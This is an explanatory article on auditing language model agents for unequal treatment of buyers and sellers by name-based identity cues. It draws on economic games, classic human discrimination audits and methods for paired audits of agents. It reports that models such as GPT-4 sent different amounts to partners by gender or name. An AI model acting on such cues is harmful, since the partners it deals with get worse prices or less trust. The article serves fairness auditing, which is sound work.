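# Do language model agents treat human partners differently by perceived identity in economic exchanges?

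## What would count as an agent treating partners differently?

A language model agent is a language model that makes decisions or takes actions in a task, such as sending an offer or accepting a price, rather than only answering questions. Such agents have started to appear in everyday commerce. Meta (2026) lets people who sell on Facebook Marketplace use its AI to draft and send replies when buyers ask whether an item is available. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in the company's San Francisco office, agents bargained over the belongings of 69 employees and made deals without human approval. Messages to such agents often contain a name, a style of writing or a mention of a job, and any of these could change what the sender gets.

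An agent selling a used bicycle for $120 might receive identical messages from two buyers, Greg Becker and Jamal Washington, asking whether the bike is still available and whether the agent would accept $90. The agent might then offer the bike to Becker for $100 and to Washington for $110.

The bicycle's owner is the user, the person the agent acts for (called the principal in law and economics). Becker and Washington are partners, the people on the other side of the exchange. Their names are identity cues, pieces of text from which a reader may infer a person's group or status. One pair of replies proves little because a language model's output is partly random, so Becker might get $100 in one run and $110 in the next. For this reason, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, put every combination of name and question to their models 100 times. The measure of interest is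 the disparity, the average difference in treatment between two groups of cues, in the units of the outcome (here, dollars). A paired audit is a test that changes only the cue between otherwise identical cases.

The agent can also treat buyers differently in ways other than price. It might hold the bike for one buyer on a promise but ask the other for a deposit, which is a difference in trust more than in price.

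### What the games measure

Haggling mixes several motives. Experimental economists separate them with small games whose rules fix what each player can do and earn. Researchers have run these games on language models with few changes.

The trust game comes from a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) describes the rules. Each player starts with $10. The sender passes any whole number of dollars, *s*, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver chooses an amount, *r*, to return. The sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the receiver with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. If the sender passes $5 and gets $7 back, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $18. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 senders in the experiment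 passed something on, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's summary for students, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between themselves and a recipient. Because the recipient cannot respond, the gift measures generosity. Cox saw that generosity also affects the trust game, since a sender may send money without expecting any back. He therefore ran a dictator game with the same tripling and counted as trust only the extra amount that people sent when the other player could return some.

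The subtraction makes a large difference for language models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had models play both games and compared the results with Cox's human data. People sent $6.00 on average in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, where nothing could come back, so trust accounts for $2.40. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, which leaves $0.60. If such a model sends less to partners with one group of names, mistrust is only one possible explanation, and perhaps not the most likely.

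In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that offers usually average 40 to 50% of the sum, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once an offer drops below 20%. A proposer may therefore make a decent offer out of generosity or fear of rejection. *Bargaining by Children* (Harbaugh, Krause and Liday, 2003) separates these motives by having the same people also play the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. It cites an earlier experiment with adults and real money, *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994), in which ultimatum offers averaged 46% of the sum and dictator gifts 22%. This comparison suggests that proposers give roughly half of the typical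 offer to avoid rejection.

An audit can make the same comparison. An agent that gives Becker and Washington equal amounts in the dictator game but offers Washington less in the ultimatum game is acting as if Washington would settle for less. When the agent is the responder, the audit can also measure the smallest offer it accepts from each of them.

The prisoner's dilemma measures cooperation. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting then pays more whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. An agent that defects more often against some partners may be exploiting them or guarding against their defection, and its choices alone don't show which.

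Simple price bargaining has looser rules, with the sides exchanging offers until they agree or give up. They divide the surplus, which is the gap between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. In Project Deal, the seller's agent priced a broken folding bike at about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the seller would have accepted $35 and the buyer would have paid $85, the surplus is $50, of which the seller gets $30 and the buyer $20. In a parallel run with the same seller and buyer, a weaker model represented the seller and sold the bike for $38, which on the same assumptions leaves the seller $3. The $27 difference in price shows how much money can move between two people without either side breaking a rule, though it had nothing to do with anyone's identity. Anthropic found that participants with weaker agents did not notice their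 disadvantage.

A model can treat partners differently without owning money or wanting any. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) treats discrimination as a property of behaviour, separate from the preferences and beliefs behind it. An agent's behaviour is observable, and its choices in deployment determine what the partner pays or receives. People also apply norms to these choices. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom about ways of splitting £10. They rated splits by a language model acting for a person as less appropriate than the same splits by the person, although the most common answer did not change.

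A model in a simulated game is never paid, which leaves some doubt about whether laboratory results show how it would act when its offer goes to a real buyer. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate their ultimatum results when they paid the players, but not when they didn't.

### Predicting, advising, deciding and negotiating

Studies of language models and identity often share a vocabulary of trust, offers and bias while asking the models to do quite different things.

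Some studies ask the model for a prediction. In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) told models that Ms. Lopez has $10 and Mr. Tsosie has $2, explained the rules, and asked how much Ms. Lopez will pass on. They calculated the average transfer from the probabilities the model gave to each whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. The model is not a player in this game, so it withholds nothing from Mr. Tsosie even if it predicts that he will receive less. A disparity in its predictions may reflect a stereotype or a fact about the world, because if people do send less to some groups, an accurate forecast would also differ by name.

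Other studies ask the model for advice. In one scenario from Salinas and colleagues, a user wants to buy a bicycle from a named person and asks the model for a price. The model is making a recommendation to the user, so a low figure can hurt the seller only if the user acts on it.

In a third group of studies, the model makes decisions as a party to the exchange. Xie and colleagues gave the model the sender's part in the trust game. When they specified the other player's gender, GPT-4 sent women 55 cents more and men 21 cents less than it sent a player of unstated gender, a gap of 76 cents. Sending money is an action towards a partner, but each model played 53 invented characters with names, ages and jobs. The gap may therefore partly reflect how the model portrays such people rather than how it would act as itself, which makes the design similar to asking a model to predict what people would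 do.

The last measure is the outcome of a negotiation over several turns, as in Project Deal. It is the closest to commercial use but the hardest to interpret, because the partner's moves also affect the result. If Washington pays more than Becker after six messages, the agent may have opened higher with him, or he may have conceded sooner. An audit can control for this by scripting identical messages for both partners, or by comparing the agent's first offers, before the conversations diverge.

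Only an agent's decisions and negotiations count as treatment of a partner. Its predictions and advice can reveal associations that might later affect its actions, but showing that they do requires separate evidence. Even people don't always act as they say they would. Harbaugh and colleagues asked children whether they would reject unfair ultimatum offers and then watched them play. The children had substantially overstated their readiness to reject, and all of the exaggeration came from boys.

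### Dislike, belief and the same disparity

If a careful audit confirmed the $10 gap on the bicycle, economists would still want to know what caused it. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike or lower regard, whatever the decision-maker believes about how its members behave. Statistical discrimination means treating a group differently because of those beliefs. Bohren and colleagues argue that the beliefs can be false, although economists often assume they are correct. Their paper also shows that a disparity alone is not enough to tell whether taste, correct beliefs or false beliefs caused it.

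For example, suppose an agent sets its price so that the price multiplied by the probability that the buyer turns up and pays equals $88. If it puts that probability at 88% for Becker and 80% for Washington, it asks Becker for $100 and Washington for $110. An agent that put the probability at 88% for both men, but required an expected $96.80 from Washington instead of $88, would ask for the same prices. Many combinations of a lower probability and a higher required amount for Washington would also produce a price of $110. If both men are in fact equally reliable, the first agent is discriminating statistically on a false belief.

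Knowing the facts about the groups does not fully solve the problem. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, people in the role of employers offered American workers lower wages than Indian workers for a task at which the two groups did equally well. The employers had wrongly predicted that Americans would do much worse, and their offers moved in the expected direction once they saw the true averages. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that the employers disliked Americans.

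Comparing behavior across two games can also help separate stereotypes from taste. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, found that Jewish participants in Israel systematically mistrusted men of Eastern origin in the trust game. Results from the dictator game, where beliefs about repayment don't affect the choice, suggested that the cause was mistaken stereotypes rather than taste. Stereotypes should also matter less in the decision to return money, as Gereke and Ruedin (2023) explain in *Shared Nationality in Social Exchange*, because the person returning it already knows how much the sender trusted them and runs no risk. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, describes an experiment in which people repaid the trust of immigrants about 4.5 percentage points less often than that of others, and interprets the gap as taste.

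For a language model, "taste" can mean whatever disparity remains once beliefs about the partner's behaviour no longer affect the choice, without implying any feeling. Distinguishing taste from belief is still useful in practice because reliable information about a partner might remove a disparity that rests on a false belief, but there is less reason to expect it to remove other disparities.

### Like cases and unequal results

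So far the agent has given two people different answers to the same message. Groups can also fare unequally when the agent applies one rule to everyone. Suppose it quotes every buyer $100 but sells only to those who can collect the bike within the hour. If buyers from one group mostly live across town, that group ends up with fewer bikes.

United States law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Salinas and colleagues describe disparate treatment as intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or gender. Disparate impact occurs when a decision or policy that does not depend on the characteristic still affects groups differently and lacks a sound justification. Salinas and colleagues give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court found disparate impact in a company's policy of requiring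 a high school diploma for promotion. The policy disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job.

Salinas and colleagues classify their name audit as a test of disparate impact because it identifies the effect of a name, which correlates with race, and not the effect of race itself. They note that some legal scholars disagree. An agent that quotes one partner $100 and another $110 in reply to identical messages has treated like cases differently in the ordinary sense, however a court would classify it.

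A paired audit, however, would miss the unequal effect of the collection rule. It gives Becker and Washington the same message and address, so the agent applies the rule to both and the measured disparity is zero. An auditor would need records of who got the bicycles to find the unequal result, and to judge it would have to ask whether the seller had a good reason to want the bike gone within the hour.

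## How do paired tests detect discrimination between people?

Sales records rarely show whether a seller treats people differently because of who they are. If a shop's Black customers pay more for bicycles than its white customers, the Black customers may have chosen better bicycles or haggled less. Researchers can adjust for what the records contain, but not for other things the seller saw. Adjustment can even hide discrimination. Bertrand and Duflo (2016), in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, give the example of minority workers who move into industries that treat them fairly. Comparing wages within each industry might then show no gap, even though discrimination led the workers to move.

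Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a bicycle seller would quote a price *b* if Becker signed a message and a price *w* if Washington signed it. The effect of the name on the price is then *w* − *b*. The researcher sees only one of the two prices, since a human seller cannot answer the same first message twice. But if the researcher tosses a coin to choose the name on each of several hundred messages, the two sets of messages and their recipients will be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. The difference between the two average prices then estimates the average of *w* − *b*, without any assumption about why the sellers set the prices they did.

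### Testers in car showrooms

In-person audits send people into real transactions. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. A white man and a second tester, who was a Black man, a Black woman or a white woman, visited each dealership separately and bargained for the same model. All the testers were 28 to 32 years old and had three or four years of education after high school. They wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and said they could arrange their own financing.

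They also followed a script. The tester waited for the dealer to name a price, then offered the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships the tester then split the difference each time, so if the tester offered $10,000 and the dealer replied with $12,000, the tester next offered $11,000. At others the tester raised the offer each time by 20% of the remaining distance to the sticker price, whatever the dealer did. The visit ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining, and no tester bought a car.

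Dealers' first offers to white men averaged about $1,019 above cost. First offers were $935 higher for Black men, $318 higher for Black women, and $109 higher for white women, though the difference for white women was small enough to be chance. Bargaining lowered every group's price but widened the gap for Black testers, to $1,101 for men and $411 for women. In 43.5% of the pairs, the white man's first offer was lower than the price the other tester reached after bargaining, which took 45 minutes on average. Testers said very little before the first offer, so differences in bargaining skill can hardly explain the gap in first offers. White men got the better final offer in only two thirds of the pairs, so a single pair of visits would often have been misleading.

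The main weakness of the design is that the testers may differ in ways other than race. Researchers can randomize which tester goes in first, but they can't randomly assign race, so the effect of any other difference between the Black and white testers can be mistaken for an effect of race. Only five Black men took part in Ayres and Siegelman's study. They found little sign that results depended on the individual tester, but acknowledged that they could not check for differences that went along with race or gender. Testers who know the purpose of a study may also behave in ways that produce the expected result, so Ayres and Siegelman told theirs only that the study was about how sellers negotiate, and did not mention that a second tester would visit.

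Household survey data on car purchases show no racial difference in average markups, although prices varied more among minority buyers. The survey and paired-test results could both be right, because the testers all bargained in one prescribed way at dealerships the researchers picked, while real buyers choose where to shop and how hard to bargain.

The dealers' reasons remained unclear. Black testers fared no better at Black-owned dealerships, though the sample included only nine. Ayres and Siegelman leaned towards the explanation that dealers were guessing how much each customer would pay, but found no strong support for any one theory. Dealers could guess this way without expecting Black customers to pay more on average. Some dealerships may earn up to half their profit from a tenth of their sales, so they can gain by quoting a whole group high opening prices if it contains a few more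 people who will accept a very high price.

### Letters and listings instead of people

A correspondence test uses a letter, résumé or message instead of a tester. The researcher writes the text and puts a randomly chosen name on each copy, so the same text goes out under different names.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to find first names that were far more common among one race than the other. They also asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but not to the people they asked. Most employers received four résumés, two with each kind of name, of which one was stronger and one weaker.

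Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Eight additional years of experience would have raised the callback rate by about the same 3.2 percentage points. This difference is an average across employers who behaved very differently. No applicant got a call for 83% of the advertisements, 8.4% of employers favoured the white-sounding names, and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. The study could not measure hiring or wages, and some employers may not have noticed the names.

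Bertrand and Mullainathan also used the stronger and weaker résumés to look for a cause of the callback gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, an increase that could be due to chance. If employers had avoided Black applicants only because they feared a hidden lack of skill, better credentials should have narrowed the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. In a German experiment by Kaas and Manger, which Bertrand and Duflo review, applicants with German names got 1.29 times as many callbacks as applicants with Turkish names. Employers there seem to have used the information in the applications, because the gap disappeared when the application included a reference letter vouching for qualities such as conscientiousness.

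Paired tests can also measure differences in price in online markets. In *Race effects on eBay* (2015), Ian Ayres and two colleagues auctioned baseball cards photographed in either a dark-skinned or a light-skinned hand. Cards in the dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less, and no tester's manner could have influenced the bidders. Jennifer Doleac and Luke Stein advertised iPods in a similar way in *The Visible Hand* (2013). Black sellers received 17% fewer offers, and the buyers who wrote to them were 44% less likely to accept delivery by post, which suggests they trusted these sellers less.

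A market-wide average can hide large differences between firms. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 job applications to 108 companies, enough to estimate a gap in contact rates for each company. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

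### The unequal-variance objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that even when résumés are identical, a gap between two groups can arise solely because unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose an employer's chance of calling an applicant equals the chance that the applicant's true productivity exceeds a threshold. Given the résumé, applicants from groups A and B have the same average productivity, one point below the threshold. Their true productivity is normally distributed around that average, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The employer then calls 16% of applicants from A and 31% from B. If the researcher writes better résumés, so that the average is one point above the threshold, the employer calls 84% from A and 69% from B. The measured favouritism switches from B to A even though the employer uses the same rule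 in both cases.

The employer in this example treats the groups differently, and an applicant who got no call would have reason to complain. But the gap doesn't show that the employer dislikes either group or thinks either is less productive on average, because the direction of the gap depends on how good the résumés are.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), David Neumark proposed a correction that requires résumés of varying quality. In the example, the chance of a callback is Φ((*q* − *c*)/σ), where *q* is the average productivity that the résumé suggests, *c* is the bar, σ is the group's standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One more point of quality raises (*q* − *c*)/σ by 1/σ, which is smaller for the group with the larger spread. Comparing this increase between the two groups gives the ratio of their spreads, which the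 researcher can use to calculate what the gap would be if the spreads were equal.

The calculation assumes that employers value a given improvement equally in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's results, callbacks rose less with quality for Black-sounding names, which implies a larger spread under Neumark's assumption. When callbacks are as rare as they were here, a larger spread helps applicants, so equalising the spreads would increase the estimated penalty for a Black-sounding name. But if employers had stopped reading at the name, the weaker response to quality would not be evidence of a larger spread, and the correction would be misleading.

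### Comparing games to separate belief from taste

Bertrand and Duflo conclude that field experiments have documented discrimination well but, with a few exceptions, have struggled to link it to a particular theory. Games make this easier because a researcher can keep the partner the same and change whether beliefs about that partner matter.

Fershtman and Gneezy had Israeli students play with partners whose surnames indicated either Ashkenazi origin (families from Europe or America) or Eastern origin (families from Asia or Africa). The students trusted men with Eastern names less but showed no comparable bias in the dictator game, so Fershtman and Gneezy attributed the lower trust to stereotypes. To conclude that the stereotypes were mistaken, we also need to know how much money men of Eastern origin actually return.

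The pattern reversed in the ultimatum game, where men of Eastern origin received larger offers. Players were not more generous to them in the dictator game, so proposers probably offered more because they expected these men to reject a low offer. Different stereotypes therefore lowered the men's earnings in one game and raised them in the other, and a researcher who ran only one of these games would have been wrong about the other. Only male players discriminated.

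When the two games use the same stakes, researchers can subtract the gap in the dictator game from the gap in the trust game. Suppose people send $5.00 to partners named Becker and $4.40 to partners named Washington in the trust game, and give them $2.00 and $1.90 in the dictator game. The gap is $0.60 in the trust game and $0.10 in the dictator game. If generosity contributes the same $0.10 to both gaps, the other $0.50 must come from what senders expect to get back. This remainder is (*T*_Becker − *T*_Washington) − (*D*_Becker − *D*_Washington), where *T* is the average amount sent in the trust game and *D* is the average gift in the dictator game.

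This reasoning requires each dollar given to bring the partner the same amount in both games. Cox tripled gifts in his dictator game for this reason, but many dictator games only divide a fixed sum, and people may be more generous when each dollar they give becomes three for the partner. Generosity must also be unaffected by the chance of repayment. Someone who would give Washington $1.90 outright might feel no need to be generous once Washington can decide how to share a larger sum. Finally, if people give almost nothing to anyone in the dictator game, a real difference in regard may not show up there, and subtracting will wrongly count it as a difference in beliefs.

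The $0.50 may also reflect more than the sender's forecast of average returns. A sender could expect the same average from both men but feel less certain about Washington, or could mind being cheated by him more than by Becker, which is closer to taste than to belief. People also send money for reasons other than hope of profit. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that senders in the original trust game lost money on average, as they have in many repetitions since.

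The remainder is also less precise than either gap. If each gap has a standard error of $0.15 and the estimates are independent, the remainder has a standard error of about $0.21. A remainder of $0.50 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly $0.08 to $0.92.

A small gap in the trust game can be the net result of two larger gaps in opposite directions. Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2022), in *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, had 1,078 Jewish Israelis from a representative panel play the dictator game and the trust game with computer programs that they believed to be people, identified by name and city. Feldman and colleagues report that participants discriminated against ultra-Orthodox partners in the dictator game but favoured them in the trust game. People may think a group is honest without feeling generous towards it, and the effects of these two attitudes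 would partly cancel out in the trust game. The evidence is weak, however, because average gifts in the dictator game did not differ significantly between partners.

Bertrand and Duflo describe a study in which John List found that minority buyers at a sports card market received lower offers, and then had dealers play a dictator game in a laboratory. The dealers gave money to non-white men about as often as to white men, which List took as evidence against taste-based discrimination. Bertrand and Duflo reply that the dealers' behaviour in the game cannot by itself prove that taste-based discrimination played no part in their sales.

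Adding an anonymous partner shows whether a gap in treatment comes from penalising one group or favouring the other. Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2005) found that Flemish and Walloon players in Belgium treated their own group like anonymous partners and the other group worse, while ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel treated secular partners like anonymous ones and favoured their own group. A test with only the two named groups would have shown a gap in both countries, but not this difference.

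The size of the gap also depends on which cue the players see and who the players are. In Falk and Zehnder (2013), *A city-wide experiment on trust discrimination*, about 1,000 residents of Zurich sent different amounts depending on the district where the other player lived. In Lane (2023), *The strategic use of social identity*, students in the United Kingdom played trust and dictator games in which they might learn one of five facts about their partner. They discriminated by far the most over whether the partner had supported leaving the European Union, and much less over gender or ethnicity. Students from ethnic minorities favoured their own group, but white students did not.

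### What carries over to software

An auditor can send a language model the same first message in two independent conversations, once under the name Becker and once under the name Washington. The auditor then sees how the same model replies to each name, whereas a test on people has to estimate this from different sellers. No human testers are involved, so their manner and expectations can't vary with the name, and the test doesn't take up 45 minutes of a dealer's time with a customer who will never buy.

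Low cost also helps with the unequal-variance objection, which still applies whenever an agent makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hold the bicycle without a deposit. The auditor can vary how reliable the buyer sounds across a wide range and see directly whether the gap changes direction, relying less on Neumark's assumption.

Repeated tests of one model can show very precisely how it behaves with a given set of instructions, but not how other models would behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan's advertisements came from many employers, so their average describes part of a job market. A thousand replies from one model about one bicycle are more like a thousand visits to the same car dealership. A buyer who gets a bad price from one dealer can try another, but this helps less if the same model answers for both.

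The human tests also relied on employers and dealers having no reason to suspect a test. Language models learn from public text that probably includes discussions of these experiments, so an auditor who reuses the names Lakisha and Jamal may partly measure how a model responds to a famous study.

The subtraction between games can also be done for a model, but the result is harder to interpret because the model does not keep any money that comes back. The amounts sent can also limit how much of a difference between partners expected returns could explain. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 sent only $0.60 more in the trust game than in the dictator game. If such a model sent Becker the usual $0.60 extra and showed the invented $0.50 remainder between Becker and Washington, it would send Washington only $0.10 more than it would have given him with no prospect of return.

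## How is a paired audit of an agent built, and how large must it be?

To learn how an agent treats two groups of people, an auditor can send it the same message under names that represent each group and compare the replies. The auditor has to decide what task to set, which of the agent's actions to measure, which names to use, and how many replies to collect. The number of replies is easy to get wrong because model calls are cheap and a very large sample looks convincing.

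### The task and the outcome

The auditor first writes everything the agent will read except the identity cue: the user's instructions, the rules of the game or the details of the sale, and the partner's message. If the agent is already in use, the audit should use its real instructions, since the same model may act differently with different instructions. Only the cue changes between paired cases.

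A small pilot shows whether the text leaves the agent anything to decide. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models read cases of patients in pain, rate the pain and recommend treatment. The pilot cases included the patient's own rating, which the four models repeated in 61% to 100% of their responses. A copied number cannot differ by race or sex, so they removed the patient's rating. An instruction such as "accept anything above $90" could spoil an audit of the bicycle seller in the same way. An outcome can also hide favouritism if it is already at its maximum, since an agent that sends the full $10 to nearly everyone cannot send more to the partners it favours.

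The pilot should also check that the agent understands the rules. Wei and colleagues wrote three questions to test this. Their trust game gives the sender $10 and the receiver $2. If the sender passes $4, the model should answer that the receiver gets $12 and then has $14, and that the sender has $6 left.

In a trust game, the outcome is the amount sent. In bargaining, the auditor can measure the opening offer, the concession (how far the agent moves from its opening offer), whether the two sides reach agreement, or the partner's share of the surplus. The opening offer is the easiest to interpret because both partners have sent the same words up to that point. The partner's share of the surplus is closer to what a partner cares about, but the auditor must count each failed deal as a gain of zero. Suppose the bicycle's owner would accept as little as $80 and each buyer would pay up to $110.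 The agent sells to Becker at $95 in all ten conversations, and to Washington at $95 in six out of ten. The average sale price is the same for both men, but Becker gains an average of $15 per conversation and Washington only $9.

The auditor should name one primary outcome before collecting data, because choosing among four afterwards makes it too easy to find one that shows a gap.

### Names and scenarios

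A model may react to a name for reasons unrelated to the group the name is meant to represent. In one part of their audit, Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex. One model gave white men slightly lower pain ratings than every other group, but almost all of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Baker's and only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but if Baker had been their only white man, they might have reported a group pattern that applied to one name.

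Readers must also associate each name with the intended race. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) collected 44,170 judgements of 600 full names from 4,026 people in the United States. Some respondents misread even the clearest names, with 93% taking Thomas Wagner to be white and 89% taking Lakisha Jackson to be Black. Misreading usually shrinks the measured disparity. If a model mistook one name in ten from each group for a name from the other, a true gap of $0.50 would appear as $0.40. Respondents also inferred different levels of income and education, and different citizenship, from the names, so a gap between names may not be due to race.

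A model may not associate a name with the same race that people do. Wei and colleagues therefore asked each base model (a model without training to follow instructions) whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true. For each race, they kept the 34 combinations of title and surname that the model classified most clearly. Titles affected the classification, since one small model identified Mr. Bean as white but not Ms. Bean. The instruction-tuned models refused to infer race from names, but their predictions still varied with the names.

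An auditor should also check whether the names on a list share first names or surnames. Crabtree and colleagues made 100 names for each of four groups by combining ten first names with ten surnames. If a model reacts to the first name and the surname separately, the auditor learns no more about the group from the 100 combinations than from ten full names that share no parts.

The next step is to cross the names with several scenarios, so that every name appears in every scenario. This keeps differences between scenarios out of the comparison between names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) crossed 12 applications with 40 names in each of three fields, which gave 480 cases per field. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of the audit with new wording, their schedule accidentally gave the Black names weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating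 points. The penalty fell to 0.01 when they compared the names on the same applications.

Using several scenarios also makes the audit less dependent on the quirks of any one. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls when measuring a model's stereotyping. Using one question template for every call gave an estimate 10.6 points off the average over 18 conditions, while spreading the calls at random gave an estimate 1.9 points off.

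### Running the calls

Each case should go to the agent in a new session with any long-term memory switched off. Otherwise the agent could compare a buyer named Washington with the previous buyer, or detect that only the names change.

The cases should be run in random order, because a company may alter a hosted model during the audit. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on car prices and shuffled the names within each run. But they ran the cases with explicit racial labels separately from those with names alone, and acknowledge that they cannot rule out a change in the service between the two runs.

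The auditor should also fix the exact model version, provider and settings. Young and Matthews blocked their requests from going to substitute providers and recorded the time of each request. They ran one model, Gemma 3 12B, both as a compressed copy on their own computer and through a commercial service. The hosted copy recommended the higher opioid dose about 24 percentage points more often, although the serving software and prompt format also differed.

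Some replies will contain no usable answer. Young and Matthews saved every response before extracting the answer and found 70 invalid responses among 58,080. To test whether invalid responses depended on the patient's identity, they shuffled them among the identities within each case, and found no sign of dependence. With an agent that trades, a refusal may itself be unequal treatment. If the agent declines to play with Washington in 5% of runs and the auditor drops those runs, part of the disparity disappears from the data. The auditor can report each group's refusal rate and the average amount sent, counting each refusal as $0.

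### Sampled answers and expected values

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. Some systems let the auditor read these probabilities and calculate the expected amount sent, E[*x*] = Σ *x* · *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model sends *x* dollars. If the model assigns a probability of 65% to $5, 20% to $3 and 15% to $7, the expected amount is 3.25 + 0.60 + 1.05 = $4.90. Each sampled answer would be $3, $5 or $7, so the auditor would need to average many of them to get close to $4.90.

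Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation where it is possible, because it removes the noise from sampling entirely. But it suits few agents:

- An answer may take more than one token. A model that writes "10" as "1" and then "0" gives the amounts $1 and $10 the same first token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most commercial services also reveal only the few most likely tokens.
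- Many models now reason at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the reasoning may already have settled the answer, so the probabilities after it describe only that one line of reasoning.
- The first token may not match the reply. According to *My Answer is C* (2024), it often misrepresents what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where they may refuse.

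Sampled answers are the safer choice for an agent that reasons or writes messages. Expected values work best when the answer is one short number, and the auditor should check them against some sampled answers.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, unless the agent will run at the lower setting in actual use. Suppose the probabilities above are for Becker, while for Washington the probabilities are 55% for $5, 35% for $3 and 10% for $7. The expected amounts are $4.90 for Becker and $4.50 for Washington. At a temperature of zero, the model would send both men $5, and the gap of $0.40 would disappear. With other probabilities, a tiny difference could change the most likely answer from $5 to $3 and produce a gap of $2.

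### Scripted and live partners

In bargaining over many turns, the auditor also has to decide what the partner does after the first message. The simplest script is a fixed list of offers, such as $80, then $85, then $90, which both buyers follow whatever the agent replies. If the agent asks Becker for $100 and Washington for $110 but accepts $90 from both, the final prices show no gap.

A script can also be a rule, like the one the testers followed in the Chicago car showrooms. If each buyer starts at $80 and then splits the difference, Becker's second offer is $90 and Washington's is $95. An agent that accepts both offers charges Washington $5 more. The same agent can therefore show a gap of zero or $5 depending on the script, so the auditor should report the opening offers and concessions along with the final price, and preferably use more than one script.

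A scripted buyer has no reply when the agent asks a question that the script doesn't cover. A second language model can play the buyer and reply sensibly, but it may bargain differently when its instructions say that its name is Washington. The auditor can prevent this by leaving the name out of the buyer model's instructions and adding it only to the messages that the agent receives. Any difference between the two conversations then comes from chance or from the agent's response to the name.

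Human partners are the most realistic and the most expensive. If the auditor assigns names at random, differences in skill between the people balance out on average, though they make each result noisier. If people bargain under their own names, the final price reflects both the agent's behaviour and theirs, and the auditor can't use random assignment to separate the two. With any live partner, each conversation counts as one observation, because its messages depend on one another.

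### Estimating the disparity

To get the basic estimate, the auditor averages the runs for each name, averages those results over the names in each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Imperatrice and colleagues followed these steps with about 21 names per group and 100 calls per name. They calculated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new sets of names from their list.

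A mixed model does the same job when the data are less tidy. For the amount *y* that the agent sends in one run, it can take this form:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *G* + *u*(name) + *v*(scenario) + *e*

Here *G* is 1 for names in Becker's group and 0 for names in Washington's, so *b* is the disparity in dollars. The term *u* lets each name have its own average, *v* does the same for each scenario, and *e* is the remaining variation from run to run. Statisticians call *u* and *v* random intercepts because the model treats the names and scenarios as draws from larger populations. In the lme4 package for the statistical language R, the formula is `y ~ G + (1|name) + (1|scenario)`.

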